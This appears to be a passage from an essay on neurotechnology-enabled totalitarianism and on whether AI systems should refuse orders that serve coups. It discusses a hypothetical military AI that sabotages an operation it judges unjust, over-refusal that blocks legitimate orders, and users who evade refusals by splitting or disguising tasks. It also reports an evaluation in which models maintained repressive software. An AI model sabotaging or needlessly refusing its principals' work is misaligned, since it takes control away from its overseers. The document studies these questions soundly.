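Sharing a stop also works only if the people who hold it can make up their own minds. Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argued that brain-computer interfaces could take away that ability and make totalitarian rule permanent. A dictator can watch what officials do but can't tell which of them are only pretending to be loyal. A device that read their brains might reveal who is pretending. If it could also write to the brain, it could punish disloyal thoughts with pain or prevent the anger behind them. The police could put an implant in a captured rebel, who would then willingly lead them to the others.

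Dictatorships today fall to coups, uprisings and foreign armies. In Rafferty's account, implants would prevent the coups and uprisings, and nuclear weapons would deter the armies. Democracies would still occasionally collapse, but no dictatorship would turn back into a democracy, so over enough centuries the whole world would become totalitarian.

Rafferty estimated the chance of this happening within 100 years by multiplying five probabilities: that companies develop the technology and it becomes widespread (0.7), that some government uses it to control its people (0.3), that such rule spreads around the world (0.05), that it reaches everyone (0.9), and that it lasts indefinitely (0.9). The result is about 0.85 percent. He considered these figures conservative, and a less cautious set gave 5.4 percent. Rafferty (2021) made the same case in the *Journal of Futures Studies*.

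The figure of 0.7 seems much too high for a conservative estimate. Rafferty based it on a survey that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2100, and on his assumption that the implants would be easier to build. Carl Shulman replied that reading and controlling minds might well be harder, because experiments on living brains are difficult, and that advanced AI would probably come first. AI has advanced much further than implants since 2020, which supports Shulman. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.1 reduces the total to about 0.1 percent.

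Shulman also doubted that a device could easily read complex thoughts, because each brain develops its own way of representing them. Other readers pointed out that the scheme needs cheap, precise implants that can both read and write, and that regulators might allow implants only for medical use. People might also learn to think disloyal thoughts in a form the device didn't recognize.

Free societies could use the same technology to protect themselves. Shulman imagined security forces swearing to defend the constitution while a device confirmed that they meant it, and national leaders proving that they had no secret weapons program. Those uses would make the world safer, but they too would give someone access to other people's thoughts.

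But a ruler wouldn't need to put implants in a whole population. Controlling the few thousand guards, officers and officials who could carry out a coup might be enough, so the price of the device matters less than some critics suggest.

Armed forces are already interested in related devices. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* describes US Air Force work with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention through brain signals, and a helmet that another firm is developing to monitor helicopter pilots. These devices only monitor their users, but Kamienski expects the next ones to also stimulate the brain to reduce any fear or overload they detect.

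Kamienski doesn't think a device that reads a soldier's brain could implant goals. But it might still be misused, because a soldier who feels no dread when ordered to fire on a crowd may be less likely to refuse. Kamienski also asks who would answer for a wrongful act if the device had misread the soldier's brain, since the soldier, the commander and the manufacturer could each blame the others.

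Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, proposed that every such interface have a fail-safe and always allow its user to override it. For example, the AI could recommend a response to a warning of incoming missiles, but the user would decide in time whether to carry it out. She also asked how courts would judge intent in a war crimes case if a machine had influenced the accused's thinking.

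A commander planning a coup would want to remove an override because it would preserve the soldier's power to refuse. Soldiers might also fail to use it. Kamienski cites research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 percent of the time, and that advice came from outside their heads.

### Whether the machine should refuse

If machines replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help with an illegitimate power grab, designers could train the machines to refuse instead. Anthropic has adopted this idea in its constitution for Claude, which asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary published by the *California Law Review*, stresses that the constitution encourages such refusals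 rather than merely permitting them.

Anthropic tries to keep Claude stoppable by letting it refuse tasks but not undermine legitimate efforts to oversee it or shut it down. The company accepts that this rule holds even if breaking it would prevent someone else's attack with a biological weapon. In principle, then, people could shut Claude down but couldn't make it help with a coup.

The distinction is harder to keep when stopping something requires the machine's help. A minister might order an AI that runs a country's air defenses to shut down the radars and hand control to human crews. The order could be a sensible precaution or the start of a coup. If the AI wrongly suspects a coup and refuses, it has blocked a legitimate stop just by declining an order. A brake outside the model, like the one Nadella proposes, would let the minister halt the system anyway, but it would work equally well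 for a minister planning a coup.

Refusal can also stop things that people want to keep running. If copies of one model do most of a ministry's work and all refuse at once, the ministry shuts down. The ability to halt that work gives the model power over the people who depend on it.

Most of a model's refusals could be mistaken even if the model is very accurate. Suppose ten out of a million orders serve a power grab. A model that refuses 90 percent of those and only 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones will refuse nine harmful orders and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99 percent of its refusals will be wrong. An organization would therefore want someone to review the refusals and overrule the model when it is wrong. But if the reviewer is the person planning the power grab, they can overrule the nine correct refusals too.

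One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objected that values built into a powerful machine might be impossible to change if they turned out terrible. He preferred machines that follow their controllers' intentions, because people can still adjust those. Another replied that refusing to help with a coup is a natural extension of refusing to help build a bomb. But he conceded that a model trained to defend itself against every attempt to misuse it will acquire more and more values of its own, which eventually becomes unsafe unless researchers get better at teaching values.

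MacAskill and Davidson show how an ethical machine could backfire, though they don't say whether machines should be obedient or ethical. In one of their scenarios, a military AI with an exemplary character concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president calls the AI a dangerous ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's model that just follows instructions. In a better version, both political parties have helped write rules about which operations the AI will support, and the public has been able to test them. Sabotage goes well beyond what Anthropic allows Claude, but a plain refusal might provoke the same reaction.

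MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that competition will leave designers little choice, since customers may prefer a model that never refuses. Determined users can also trick a model, retrain it, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. But MacAskill and Davidson argue that constitutional crises are rare, so a company could train its model to refuse in one without losing many customers.

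People can already get AI models to help with repression by splitting up or disguising the task. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the direct requests and Gemini resisted most, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. When Hall asked for a routine change to software that was plainly built for repression, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores without questioning what the database was for. Other AI models scored the answers, and the companies have since released newer versions, so the exact rates may not hold. But the test shows that a model can refuse to design a repressive system and still help maintain one.

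Hall sees merit in both sides of the dispute over whether models should refuse orders. If they never refused, they could become tools for anyone who wants to oppress people. But a model often can't see enough context to tell repression from ordinary administration, and a private company that decides which orders its model will follow may be overruling an elected government. When Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." An article in Lawfare raises a similar question about where the authority to write a constitution for an AI is supposed to come from.

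A legislature would have a better claim than a company to decide which orders a machine should refuse. But a leader who controls the legislature could change the rules so that the machine no longer refuses the orders he plans to give. Anthropic anticipates this by allowing Claude to consider what checks and balances are meant to protect, even where the law no longer requires them. That could protect citizens from a leader who has rewritten the law, but it also means that a machine might refuse a lawful order because of values a private company gave it.
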